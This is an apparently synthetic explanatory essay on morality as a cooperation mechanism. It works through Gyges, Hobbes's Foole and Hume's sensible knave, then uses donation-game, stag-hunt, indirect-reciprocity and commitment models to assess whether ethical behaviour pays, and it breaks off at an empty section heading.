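# Morality as a cooperation mechanism: reputation, verifiable benevolence and the instrumental case for ethical behaviour

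## The question and the games used to study it

The instrumental case for ethics is the argument that an agent should behave ethically because this serves its other goals. The argument usually rests on cooperation. People prefer to work, trade and live with those they can trust, so a trustworthy agent gets opportunities that a dishonest one loses. On this view, morality is at least partly a cooperation mechanism, a set of habits and rules that lets agents with different aims gain from one another. Philosophers have argued over the idea since antiquity. Biologists and economists modelled it mathematically in the twentieth century, and computer scientists now study the same mechanisms among artificial agents.

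### The ring, the Foole and the knave

Plato gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Republic*. Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in Lydia who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man who each had such a ring would soon behave alike, since people are just only because they cannot safely be unjust. He does not believe this himself, but makes the argument so that Socrates will refute it.

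Glaucon then makes the test harsher by comparing a perfectly unjust man who has a spotless reputation with a perfectly just man whom everyone takes for a villain. He argues that only this comparison can settle whether justice is worth having, because a man who seems just receives honours and rewards, and nobody can tell whether he is just for their sake. The test is awkward for the instrumental case, which relies on some link between being good and being known to be good, because it removes that link by stipulation.

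Thomas Hobbes took up the challenge in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a character he calls the Foole grants that breaking a covenant is unjust but says it is not unreasonable when it brings a benefit. Hobbes answered that nobody can survive without confederates, and that a man who breaks his word, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can enter or stay in a society only if others accept him by mistake. Such a man may get lucky, Hobbes argued, but he cannot sensibly rely on other people's mistakes for his safety.

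This reply is good but has two gaps. It doesn't cover a man who breaks his word in secret, since he declares nothing. It also does less to address the Foole's main case, a prize so large, such as a kingdom, that its winner could neglect "the power of other men". Hobbes replied that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that by succeeding he would teach others to rebel in turn. This applies more to someone trying to win the throne than to someone already secure in it.

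David Hume described a subtler opponent, the "sensible knave", in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but cheats only when a single act would add a good deal to his fortune without much damage to society. Hume admitted that it would be hard to satisfy anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer. He replied instead that honest people value a clear conscience and feel an aversion to treachery that no profit outweighs. He also argued that knaves plan to cheat in moderation, then meet a temptation too big for them and lose their reputation and everyone's future trust. This second argument depends on people misjudging which exceptions are safe, so it seems reasonable against most people but weak against a very careful knave.

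### Origin, payoff and justification

Discussions of these characters often run together three questions: why moral conduct arose, whether it pays the agent, and whether its paying justifies it.

Glaucon's speech includes an account of how justice began. People who had both done and suffered injustice found the suffering worse than the doing was good, and since they could not have one without the other, they agreed to have neither. Even if that is true, it does not show that justice benefits a particular person today. A trait could have spread because it helped people in small bands, where everyone knew everyone, and still cost someone who has it money in a large city. Hume also treated personal benefit as a separate question. After explaining why people approve of virtue, he turned to our "interested obligation" to it and asked whether someone who cares about his own happiness does best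 by practising every moral duty.

Whether a behaviour is justified is a separate question from its payoff or origin. Loyalty within a gang of thieves may benefit every member without making the thefts right. Hobbes came close to merging payoff with justification, since he held that keeping covenants is a rule of reason because breaking them tends to lead to one's own destruction. We can learn a lot about payoff and something about origin from game theory and experiments, but justification also requires a premise about what agents ought to do, which no experiment supplies.

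An altruistic act leaves the agent worse off and benefits someone else, whatever the motive. Benevolence is the motive of caring about what another gains or loses for its own sake. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004), quotes a passage in which Hume learns to "do a service to another, without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees a service in return. His act is altruistic, but he does not do it out of benevolence. Hobbes similarly held that an unjust man who refrains from a wrong out of fear remains unjust, because apparent benefit shapes his will. Hobbes was describing a disposition, a lasting tendency to choose in a certain way, including when nobody is watching. The knave and the honest man can therefore have identical records until they have a chance to do wrong safely.

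### The donation game

Researchers use very small games to study individual decisions in which the interests of the group and the individual conflict (Milinski 2026, *Economic Games*). In the donation game, one of the smallest, one player decides whether to pay a cost c so that a partner receives a larger benefit b. Paying is called cooperating, and keeping the money is called defecting. A payoff is whatever a player gains or loses, which may be money, resources or offspring.

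In this example, b = 5 and c = 1, and two players, Ann and Ben, each decide at the same time whether to give to the other. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben gives, Ann ends up with 4 if she gives too and 5 if she keeps her money. If Ben keeps his money, Ann loses 1 by giving and nothing by keeping hers. Either way, she does better by defecting, by exactly the cost of giving, 1. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 4 each.

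This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) defines the temptation to defect on a cooperator as T = b, the reward for mutual cooperation as R = b − c, the punishment for mutual defection as P = 0, and the lone cooperator's payoff as S = −c. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and here 5 > 4 > 0 > −1. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only his own payoffs to see that he should defect. He doesn't have to guess what the other will do.

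Ann's own choice changes her payoff by 1 and Ben's changes it by 5, so her payoff depends mostly on what he does. If her choice could influence his, even weakly, giving might leave her better off, but in the game as it stands her choice has no effect on his.

Benevolence would solve the problem in one sense. If Ann cared about Ben's payoff more than a fifth as much as her own, she would value his gain of 5 above her loss of 1, and she would give. But she would still be 1 poorer than if she had not cared, so benevolence explains why she cooperates without showing that she benefits from being benevolent.

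### The stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and in this game both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Some cooperation problems are less severe. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to chase a hare. In Skyrms's version, hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting stag yields 4 if both do it and 0 to a hunter who tries alone. This stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, because each hunter does best by matching the other's choice.

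In the stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other player will do, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is the temptation to defect. A player who is certain that his partner will cooperate still gains by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but has no reason to leave his post in the stag hunt. Hunting stag is the better gamble only if the chance that his partner will do so exceeds three in four, so a player who thinks the odds are even should hunt hare.

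This problem gets worse as the group grows. Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand hardly can. If a project needs everyone, and each of the other 999 people independently has a 99 per cent chance of turning up, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000.

Skyrms uses the stag hunt to reinterpret Hobbes's answer to the Foole. If two players expect to meet again often enough, reciprocity (returning help for help and harm for harm) can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Cooperation becomes the best response to a partner who reciprocates, but defection remains the best response to one who always defects. So Hobbes's answer should persuade the Foole only if he believes that the people around him will reciprocate.

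### Why defection spreads

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common, even if the players don't calculate. In biology, strategies spread by inheritance and payoffs are measured in offspring, but strategies can also spread by imitation. Suppose each person compares his latest payoff with that of someone chosen at random and, if the other did better, copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), this rule produces the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for evolving strategies. Each generation, the equation multiplies a strategy's share of the population by the ratio of its payoff to the average payoff.

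In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, played in a large population where everyone meets at random, defectors earn 5x and cooperators earn 5x − 1, where x is the share who cooperate. If 90 per cent cooperate at first and everyone has a baseline of 10 from other sources, cooperators have 13.5, defectors have 14.5, and the average is 13.6. Strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, so the cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.9 × 13.5 / 13.6, or about 89.3 per cent. Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so this share keeps falling towards zero. The average gain from the game falls with it, from 3.6 to nothing, even though selection favours the strategy with the higher payoff at every step.

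Cooperators do slightly worse still in a small group, because nobody receives his own gift. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives their exact disadvantage in a group of N as c + b/(N − 1). With eleven members, the disadvantage is 1.5, no matter how many of the others cooperate.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. It must do at least as well against itself as any alternative does against it. If the two tie, it must also do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself, since otherwise the alternative could spread by chance. In the donation game, defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 while the defectors get 0 from each other. Cooperation is not, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while the cooperators get 4. In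 the stag hunt both strategies are stable, and the starting point decides which one takes over. If more than three quarters of the population hunts stag, the rest will come to do the same, and below that threshold hare hunting takes over. Skyrms reports laboratory experiments in which most people began by hunting stag and groups usually ended up on the side of the threshold where they had started.

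The claim that defectors take over depends on the replicator equation's assumption that the game is the only source of differences in reproduction, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*. If cooperators multiply faster for some other reason, they can survive alongside defectors even when the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. This matters for biologists who study real populations, but it does little to support the instrumental case, because the cooperators' advantage comes from outside the game.

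All else equal, then, cooperation needs help. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses the term mechanism for a structure of interaction that improves cooperators' chances, and names repetition and reputation as two important ones for humans. Both are missing from a single anonymous encounter, where players can defect without later consequences, much like the wearer of the ring of Gyges. In 1950 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. Nash, who recognized early how much repetition matters, commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once.

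### The claim in three steps

The instrumental case for ethical behaviour starts from two features that anonymous encounters lack. People can partly tell who is trustworthy, and they help those who are and avoid those who aren't. Being trustworthy can therefore benefit the trustworthy person.

Trustworthy agents can do better than untrustworthy ones even if others often misjudge who is trustworthy. Suppose others help a trustworthy agent with probability p and an untrustworthy one with probability q. With b = 5 and c = 1, the trustworthy agent, who always gives, earns 5p − 1 on average, and the untrustworthy one, who never gives, earns 5q. The trustworthy agent earns more if p − q is greater than 1/5, or c/b in general. For example, if others help 60 per cent of the trustworthy and 35 per cent of the untrustworthy, the trustworthy earn 2 on average and the untrustworthy earn 1.75.

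The old challenges can be described with the same arithmetic. Gyges's ring makes p and q equal, so the reward for being trustworthy disappears. The Foole on his throne no longer needs the benefit b that others could give or withhold. The knave is harder to describe this way, because he cooperates whenever anyone might notice. If others judge him only by acts they can see, he gets the honest man's reward and also keeps what he gains by cheating unseen. Answering his challenge would require others to have some access to his disposition, and David Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become moral depends on that access. More often, others know only his past conduct, or what someone has told them about it.

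## Reputation: when helping pays because others learn of it

A person's past conduct can affect how others treat them in two ways. In direct reciprocity, someone helps a partner who is likely to help back later. In indirect reciprocity, someone helps because third parties will then be more willing to help them. Either can give an agent who cares nothing for others a reason to help. In the simplest models, both depend on what the helper gives up divided by what the recipient gains.

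### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose Ann and Ben play the donation game again, where giving costs 1 and brings the partner 5, and after each round there is a probability w that they will play another. On average they play 1/(1 − w) rounds. Ben uses tit for tat, which means that he cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever Ann did last. If Ann does the same, she earns b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. If she always defects, she earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. She does better by reciprocating if

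(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows that direct reciprocity generally requires the chance of another round to exceed c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person helped. With b = 5 and c = 1, Ann needs more than a one-in-five chance of another round. If the chance is one half, she earns 8 on average by reciprocating and 5 by defecting. If it is one in ten, she earns about 4.4 by reciprocating and does better by defecting, which still earns 5.

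The condition shows only that reciprocity survives once it is common. A reciprocator who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round, so the first few reciprocators among defectors do badly. If w is one half and x is the share of reciprocators, reciprocators earn 9x − 1 on average and defectors earn 5x, so reciprocators do better only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. This threshold falls as relationships get longer, and is one in 36 when w is 0.9. Skyrms saw the same structure, a stag hunt, in Hobbes's answer to the Foole.

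Mistakes are a bigger problem. If Ann and her partner both use tit for tat and Ann defects by accident, they will go on punishing each other. Nowak describes a generous version of tit for tat that cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or four times in five here. In a long relationship, someone who always defected against this strategy would earn 0.8 × 5 = 4 a round, the same as a cooperator. If the strategy forgave more often, defectors would earn more than cooperators.

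Traders can also create repetition within a single meeting. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, point out that strangers are unlikely to have traded closed boxes and looked inside only after parting. They could hand goods over bit by bit and stop if the other side stopped. Cooperation then depends on how many decisions the two people make, even if they meet only once. This works for goods that can be divided, such as grain or fish, but it would not have restrained Hobbes's Foole, who stood to gain a whole kingdom at once.

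### Strangers who know your record

Much human help goes to people who will never be able to return it. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. *The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2013) quotes the biologist Richard Alexander, who wrote in 1987 that "moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity". In Alexander's view, people judge how others treat third parties because they may have to deal with those others themselves.

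To derive the condition, suppose that each person acts once as a donor and once as a recipient, with different partners. Donors help unless they know that the recipient is a defector, and q is now the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. If everyone follows this policy, everyone gives once, receives once and earns b − c. A lone defector gives nothing and receives b whenever the donor doesn't know his record, so he earns (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if

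b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, more than one donor in five must know the defector's record for helping to pay. If half of them know it, people who help earn 4 and the defector earns 2.5. If only one in ten knows it, the defector earns 4.5 and defection spreads. Again, others must help the trustworthy more often than the untrustworthy, by a margin greater than c/b.

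Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, derived this rule, and their simulations show why large groups have trouble meeting it. On average, ten randomly chosen people observed each interaction. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population over time in a group of 20, 47 per cent in a group of 50 and 18 per cent in a group of 100. Cooperation fell because ten witnesses are a smaller share of a larger group, so a defector is less likely to meet one of them next.

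People must also interact often enough for defectors to lose help because of their bad reputation. In Nowak and Sigmund's simplest model, where a reputation records only a person's last decision, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the running example, this threshold is 1.5 rounds if donors always know the record, 2.3 if half of them do, and 9 if a quarter do. So q > c/b is necessary for cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

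### Image scoring and its flaw

This requires a rule for turning actions into reputations. Nowak and Sigmund used a simple one called image scoring. Everyone starts at zero, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing. Each player has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score reaches it. In one simulated population of 100, players had on average 2.5 interactions in a lifetime, so hardly anyone met the same partner twice. The thresholds were random at first, but after 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero, which meant helping anyone who had helped at least as many times as they had refused.

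Cooperation was less secure once Nowak and Sigmund added random mutations. When there are no defectors, players who help everybody do as well as discriminating players, so they can become common by chance. Defectors then prosper at their expense until discriminating players drive the defectors out, and the cycle starts again. Cooperative populations lasted much longer when the simulation left out the players who helped everybody, because their help had allowed defectors to spread.

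Image scoring also gives people a reason to help everyone, even those who refuse to help others. Suppose Ann meets Carl, who refused his last partner. If she refuses him, she saves 1 but gets a bad reputation. If half of donors will know about it, she loses 2.5 on average the next time she needs help. She should therefore help Carl, for the same reason she should help anyone else. If she refuses him anyway, Ben may refuse her, and then he gets a bad reputation too. Sigmund notes that a player who wants as much help as possible should stop discriminating, but that a group in which nobody discriminates has no defence against exploiters.

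### Justified refusals

The obvious fix is to treat a refusal as justified if the recipient had a bad reputation. Observers then need to know both that Ann refused and whom she refused. Under a family of rules called standing, a person in good standing loses it by refusing someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. Researchers call image scoring a first-order rule because it uses only the donor's action. Second-order rules also use the recipient's reputation, and third-order rules add the donor's own reputation.

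An observer who considers the donor's reputation (good or bad), the recipient's reputation (good or bad) and the donor's action (help or refuse) faces eight possible situations. The observer can give a verdict of good or bad in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Sigmund reports that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found only eight rules that can sustain cooperation while keeping out both players who always help and players who never do. Researchers call these rules the "leading eight".

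The eight rules agree on five of the eight situations. Any donor who helps a good recipient gets a good name, any donor who refuses a good recipient gets a bad one, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good name. A donor with a bad name can therefore regain a good one by helping a good recipient. The rules differ on how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses one. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. The table compares image scoring with two of the leading eight that are simpler because they ignore the donor's earlier reputation.

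| Verdict on a donor who... | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) show how well such rules survive mistakes when reputations are public, meaning that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. They calculate how much a good reputation adds to a player's future payoff, then check whether the action the rule prescribes is always the best response.

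Stern judging is a simple example. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average a player is a recipient once between one decision as a donor and the next. That next decision replaces the old reputation, so a good name is worth one act of help, b. Suppose the public verdict is wrong with probability μ. Helping a good recipient earns a good name with probability 1 − μ, and refusing earns one with probability μ, so helping pays if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping pays as long as fewer than 40 per cent of verdicts are wrong. If 2 per cent are wrong, 98 per cent of people have a good name at any time, and donors help in 98 per cent of encounters. The other 2 per cent of people are refused help because they were misjudged.

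Reputation has a harsher effect in groups than in pairs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied a game in which three players can each pay 1 into a pool, which is then multiplied and shared equally. If the multiplier is 2, a player gets back only two thirds of each unit he pays in, so he is tempted to hold back. They found 128 rules that remained stable even at a multiplier of 1.1 and kept payoffs above 90 per cent of the maximum. Under all of them, players contribute when both others have good reputations, but players with good reputations stop contributing when exactly one of the others has a bad one. This prevents free riders from becoming established, but it also denies help to an innocent player who happens to be grouped with someone who has a bad reputation.

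Under 12 of the 128 rules, Wei and colleagues also found a tipping point. If too few people start with a good reputation, almost everyone ends up with a bad one and defects, because people have few chances to redeem themselves. The two-player models don't have this problem, because an occasional mistaken good verdict is enough to start a recovery.

### When people disagree about who is good

The assumption that reputations are public is a strong one. People usually form their own opinions from what they happen to see, and those opinions can differ even if everyone uses the same moral rule. Suppose Dora thinks Carl is good and Eve thinks he is bad, because one of them misread something he did. Both watch Ann refuse to help him. Under stern judging, Eve approves of Ann and Dora disapproves, so they disagree about Ann as well. When Dora later refuses to help Ann, Eve thinks worse of Dora. A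 single misunderstanding about Carl has damaged the reputations of two people who followed the rule.

These disagreements accumulate. Suppose that everyone sees every act and that each observer independently gets 2 per cent of verdicts wrong, the same error rate that did almost no damage when reputations were public. Two observers who start in complete agreement will disagree about 4 per cent of people after everyone has acted once, 28 per cent after ten rounds, and 49 per cent after fifty. At 50 per cent, one person's opinion does not help predict another's. A donor who helps only those he believes to be good then looks good to half of the observers, and so does a donor who never helps anyone. Defectors therefore get as much help as everyone else while giving none.

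Simple standing is less fragile because observers approve of any act of help and can disagree only over refusals, but the problem still affects the whole family of rules. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier work suggests indirect reciprocity is effective only when information is reliable and public. Without such information, populations can split into subgroups that hardly cooperate with one another, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. That paper proposes a finer scale than good and bad, which people use in real life anyway, so that one misread act need not turn a good reputation into a bad one.

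Gossip also reduces disagreement. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) models gossip as a randomly picked person adopting someone else's opinions about others. In this model, disagreement is greatest when nobody gossips and disappears if gossip goes on indefinitely. If Dora and Eve had talked about Carl beforehand and agreed about him, they would have judged Ann the same way. Courts, credit registers and public ratings can produce agreement faster because everybody consults the same record. They return the group to the case where reputations are public and small errors do little harm.

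People can agree about someone's reputation and still be wrong, though. Gossip spreads false opinions as easily as true ones, and a wrong entry in a public register can lead everyone who reads it to refuse someone help. Gossipers may also have interests of their own. *The Reciprocity Gradient* treats what to say about someone and whether to help them as separate decisions, and a model that assumes honest reports leaves out the first. Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues found in a 2007 experiment that gossip swayed people even when they had seen the original behaviour for themselves.

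### Experiments with human players

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski ran an early test of indirect reciprocity in 2000. Their subjects could repeatedly give money to other players, and the recipient gained more than the donor paid. Players knew that they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, so nobody could expect a direct return. Before deciding, each donor saw how the recipient had treated others. Donors gave more often to recipients who had been generous.

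Sigmund, summarising this experiment and several that followed, reports that people known to help others usually improve their chances of getting help from third parties. He also reports that people's willingness to help often more than doubles when they know that others will learn of their decision. The second finding matters more to the instrumental case, because it suggests that people anticipate the reward and adjust their behaviour to it. It also means that much of the helping in these games disappears when nobody will hear about it.

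It is less clear which rule people use to judge one another. Glynatsi and colleagues consider human behaviour broadly consistent with the principles behind the leading eight, but note mixed evidence on whether people accept a justified refusal as justified. Sigmund doubts that people usually know enough to tell. To decide whether Ann was right to refuse Carl, an observer must know Carl's reputation, which may depend on the reputation of the person Carl refused, and so on. If people instead use something like image scoring, those who refuse defectors will sometimes suffer for it.

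Experiments on a related habit help show what reputation adds. People who have received help sometimes pass it on to a stranger, as when someone who has had a door held for them holds it for the next person. This too is sometimes called indirect reciprocity, but the helper is responding to his own good luck, not to the recipient's record. *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2016) tested this habit in a large gift-giving game and found that the cooperation did not last. That fits the theory, because someone who keeps the gift receives just as much in future.

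### Choosing partners

In the models so far, players meet at random and can punish others only by withholding help. In real life, people can also choose their partners and leave bad ones. Raihani and Bshary describe the result as a biological market, in which individuals compete to be the partner that others want. A good reputation can then bring a very large reward without making anyone else worse off. If someone chooses Ann as a business partner because she is reliable, both expect to gain.

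Leaving a bad partner is a weak sanction by itself. In the running example, someone in a steady partnership earns 4 a round. A cheat who exploits a new stranger each round earns 5 whenever the stranger cooperates, so he does better if more than four in five of the strangers he can find are cooperators. But cooperators tend to pair off and stay together, which leaves fewer of them among the strangers, and the next stranger may already have heard how he behaves. Partner choice therefore works much better with reputation.

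If people compete for partners, being decent may not be enough. The theory of competitive altruism holds that people try to appear more generous than their rivals, since the most generous get the best partners. A partnership that lasts ten rounds and brings 4 a round is worth 40, so it could be worth giving away a good deal in public to win it. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested this theory in 2007 with a cooperative game. Players gave more when others could see what they gave and use it to choose a partner for a later game, and the most generous players received more offers of partnership. In a 2010 study, Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts found that people who had contributed more to a group were more attractive as partners afterwards, and that cooperators benefited from this.

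These experiments support the idea that generous people can recover what they give, but they also show people treating generosity as advertising. The players learned to value being seen to give more than others, and they might give much less when no one was choosing among them.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber used partner choice to explain fairness in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013). Their argument depends on outside options, meaning what each person could get by working with somebody else. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn 10 together, and either could earn 5 with another partner. Neither will accept less than 5, so they can only agree on an equal split. Someone who regularly demands more will end up without partners, and someone who regularly accepts less will be exploited. If Ann contributes more than most people could, she has better outside options and can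 get a larger share, which matches a common intuition that people who contribute more should receive more.

On this argument, fairness depends on each person's alternatives. If Ben's best alternative is worth only 2 and Ann can easily replace him, she can offer him slightly more than 2 and keep nearly 8. He gains by accepting, and she loses nothing by treating him badly as long as her other partners don't mind. Partner choice therefore pushes people towards fair dealing much more strongly when they have similar options than when some of them have few.

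### Generosity as a hedge

People are often generous even where reciprocity of any kind seems impossible. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips in a foreign restaurant they never expect to revisit. In the dictator game, a laboratory version of this situation, one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say, and people often give some of it away.

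Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that such behaviour is a hedge against misjudging the situation, because nobody can be certain of never meeting someone again. A person who helps in what turns out to be a single encounter wastes one kind act, while a person who defects at the start of what turns out to be a long relationship may lose all the gains that would have followed. Since the second mistake is usually much worse, it makes sense to risk the first one often.

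In some of their simulations, helping reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3, half of all pairs met only once, and agents received an imperfect clue about which kind of pair they were in. When an agent that used the clue as well as possible concluded that it would meet its partner only once, it was still wrong 16 per cent of the time. If the partner reciprocates and lasting relationships average ten rounds, cooperating earns 2 in a single encounter and 20 in a lasting relationship, for an expected payoff of 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 20 = 4.88. Defecting earns 3 in either case. The agent should therefore cooperate, even though it is probably right that it will never see its partner again.

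Delton and colleagues let this tendency evolve in populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. At first, the agents almost never cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-off. They evolved to cooperate in 96 per cent of these cases when lasting relationships averaged ten rounds, and in 87 per cent when those relationships averaged five. In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they required could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that an encounter was one-off, and cooperated in about 60 per cent of the encounters that really were. They defected in only 1 per cent of lasting relationships.

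The result depends on how unforgiving the partners are. In the main simulations, an agent that defected at first kept defecting, and a partner who used tit for tat responded in kind, so a bad start ruined the relationship for good. Raihani and Bshary report that when Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, added strategies that could repent or forgive, the advantage of cooperating in apparent single encounters shrank greatly, and selection sometimes favoured defection. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in a commentary whose title presents his work as an independent replication of their result, so the two sides disagree even about what the new simulations showed. The hedge is worth much less if real people usually forgive a partner who cheats them at first and then behaves well, and how often they do is an empirical question.

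### Unseen acts and last rounds

Even if Delton and colleagues are right, their argument weakens as agents get better at telling single encounters from lasting relationships. When they made the clue clearer, so that agents who believed an encounter was a single one were wrong only 7 per cent of the time, the rate of cooperation fell from 96 to 47 per cent, while lasting relationships still averaged ten rounds. They expect similar reasoning to apply to the belief that nobody is watching. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which people cooperate less when their choices are anonymous or when a relationship is about to end. Some studies found that even pictures of eyes made people more generous, though others failed to replicate this.

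A calculating agent can work out how good its reputation needs to be and stop helping once it reaches that level. Nowak and Sigmund tested strategies that took into account the player's own score as well as the recipient's. When everyone knew everyone's score, the most common strategy was to help deserving recipients only while one's own score was below 1, and cooperation settled at 55 per cent. When only some players saw each act, the most common strategy was to keep helping until one's score reached 4, since many good deeds went unnoticed.

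The same calculation applies to a secret wrong. Suppose a good reputation is worth 20 in future help and an agent could gain 1 by cheating. The agent can expect to benefit from cheating if the chance of discovery is below one in twenty. If the gain is 10, the threshold rises to one half. Hume's sensible knave can therefore gain by cheating if he judges the odds well. A more valuable reputation makes the agent more careful, but it gives no reason to refrain when discovery is impossible.

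An agent who cares only about future payoffs has no reason to cooperate in a round they know is the last, even when others are watching. Suppose Ann and Ben know that they will play exactly ten rounds and that nobody else will hear about it. In the tenth round, cooperating can't earn either of them anything later, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. People seldom reason that far back, and the reasoning can't start if they don't know which round is last.

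## Why real benevolence can pay better than calculated good behaviour

Ann and Ben could cooperate in all ten rounds if each knew that the other would still cooperate in the tenth. A calculating player can't give that assurance, because he will do better by breaking his promise in the tenth round, and his partner can work this out. Someone who would keep the promise anyway, out of guilt or because he cares about his partner, gives up 1 in the last round. But if two such people recognise each other, they each earn 4 in every round, while two calculating players who reason back from the last round to the first earn nothing.

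### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his captive go. The captive promises not to go to the police, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep quiet. Both men know this, so the kidnapper reluctantly kills him. In *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, 鵜野 (2021) recounts Schelling's solution. The captive can give himself a reason to keep his promise by confessing to a crime, or committing one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

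Business partners face a milder version of the problem. Suppose Ann has money and Ben has a skill, and each earns 2 working alone. If Ann invests in Ben and he deals honestly, they earn 4 each. If he cheats, he gets 6 and she gets 0. Nobody could prove the cheating, and they will never meet again. A calculating Ben would take the 6, so Ann keeps her money and both earn 2. Ben would gladly bind himself to honesty, since he would then earn 4 instead of 2, but Ann can't rely on his promise, because once he has her money he will earn more by cheating.

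Now suppose Ben has a conscience, and would pay 3 to avoid the guilt of cheating. Cheating is then worth only 3 to him, so he deals honestly, and if Ann knows this she invests. His conscience costs him 2 once he has the money, but without it Ann would not have invested. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, call such behaviour "rationally irrational". They argue that although unselfish acts reduce an individual's fitness, a commitment to unselfishness can raise it by changing how others behave. Such a commitment can work between people who meet only once and did not choose each other.

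Ben gains only if others can tell that he has a conscience. Suppose people trust an honest agent with probability p and a dishonest one with probability q. The honest agent earns 4 when trusted and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 2p. The dishonest agent earns 6 when trusted and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 4q. The honest agent therefore earns more if p is more than twice q. If people trust 80 per cent of the honest and 30 per cent of the dishonest, the honest earn 3.6 on average and the dishonest 3.2. If they trust 50 per cent of the dishonest instead, the dishonest earn 4, which is more than the honest earn.

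Reputation also gives people some reason to behave well, but it may fail when the stakes are high. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that even people who meet constantly may seldom get the chance to do each other a great favour or a great wrong. Ann and Ben might swap small favours every week and have one opportunity in twenty years to betray each other. Losing the small favours would be too minor a loss to deter betrayal, and another opportunity of that size may never come.

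Akdeniz and van Veelen also doubt Delton and colleagues' proposal that generosity in single encounters is a hedge. They raise an objection similar to Zefferman's and cite experiments in which people could tell quite accurately whether a game had a high or low chance of being repeated. People with that skill would have less need for a hedge.

### Emotions as guarantees

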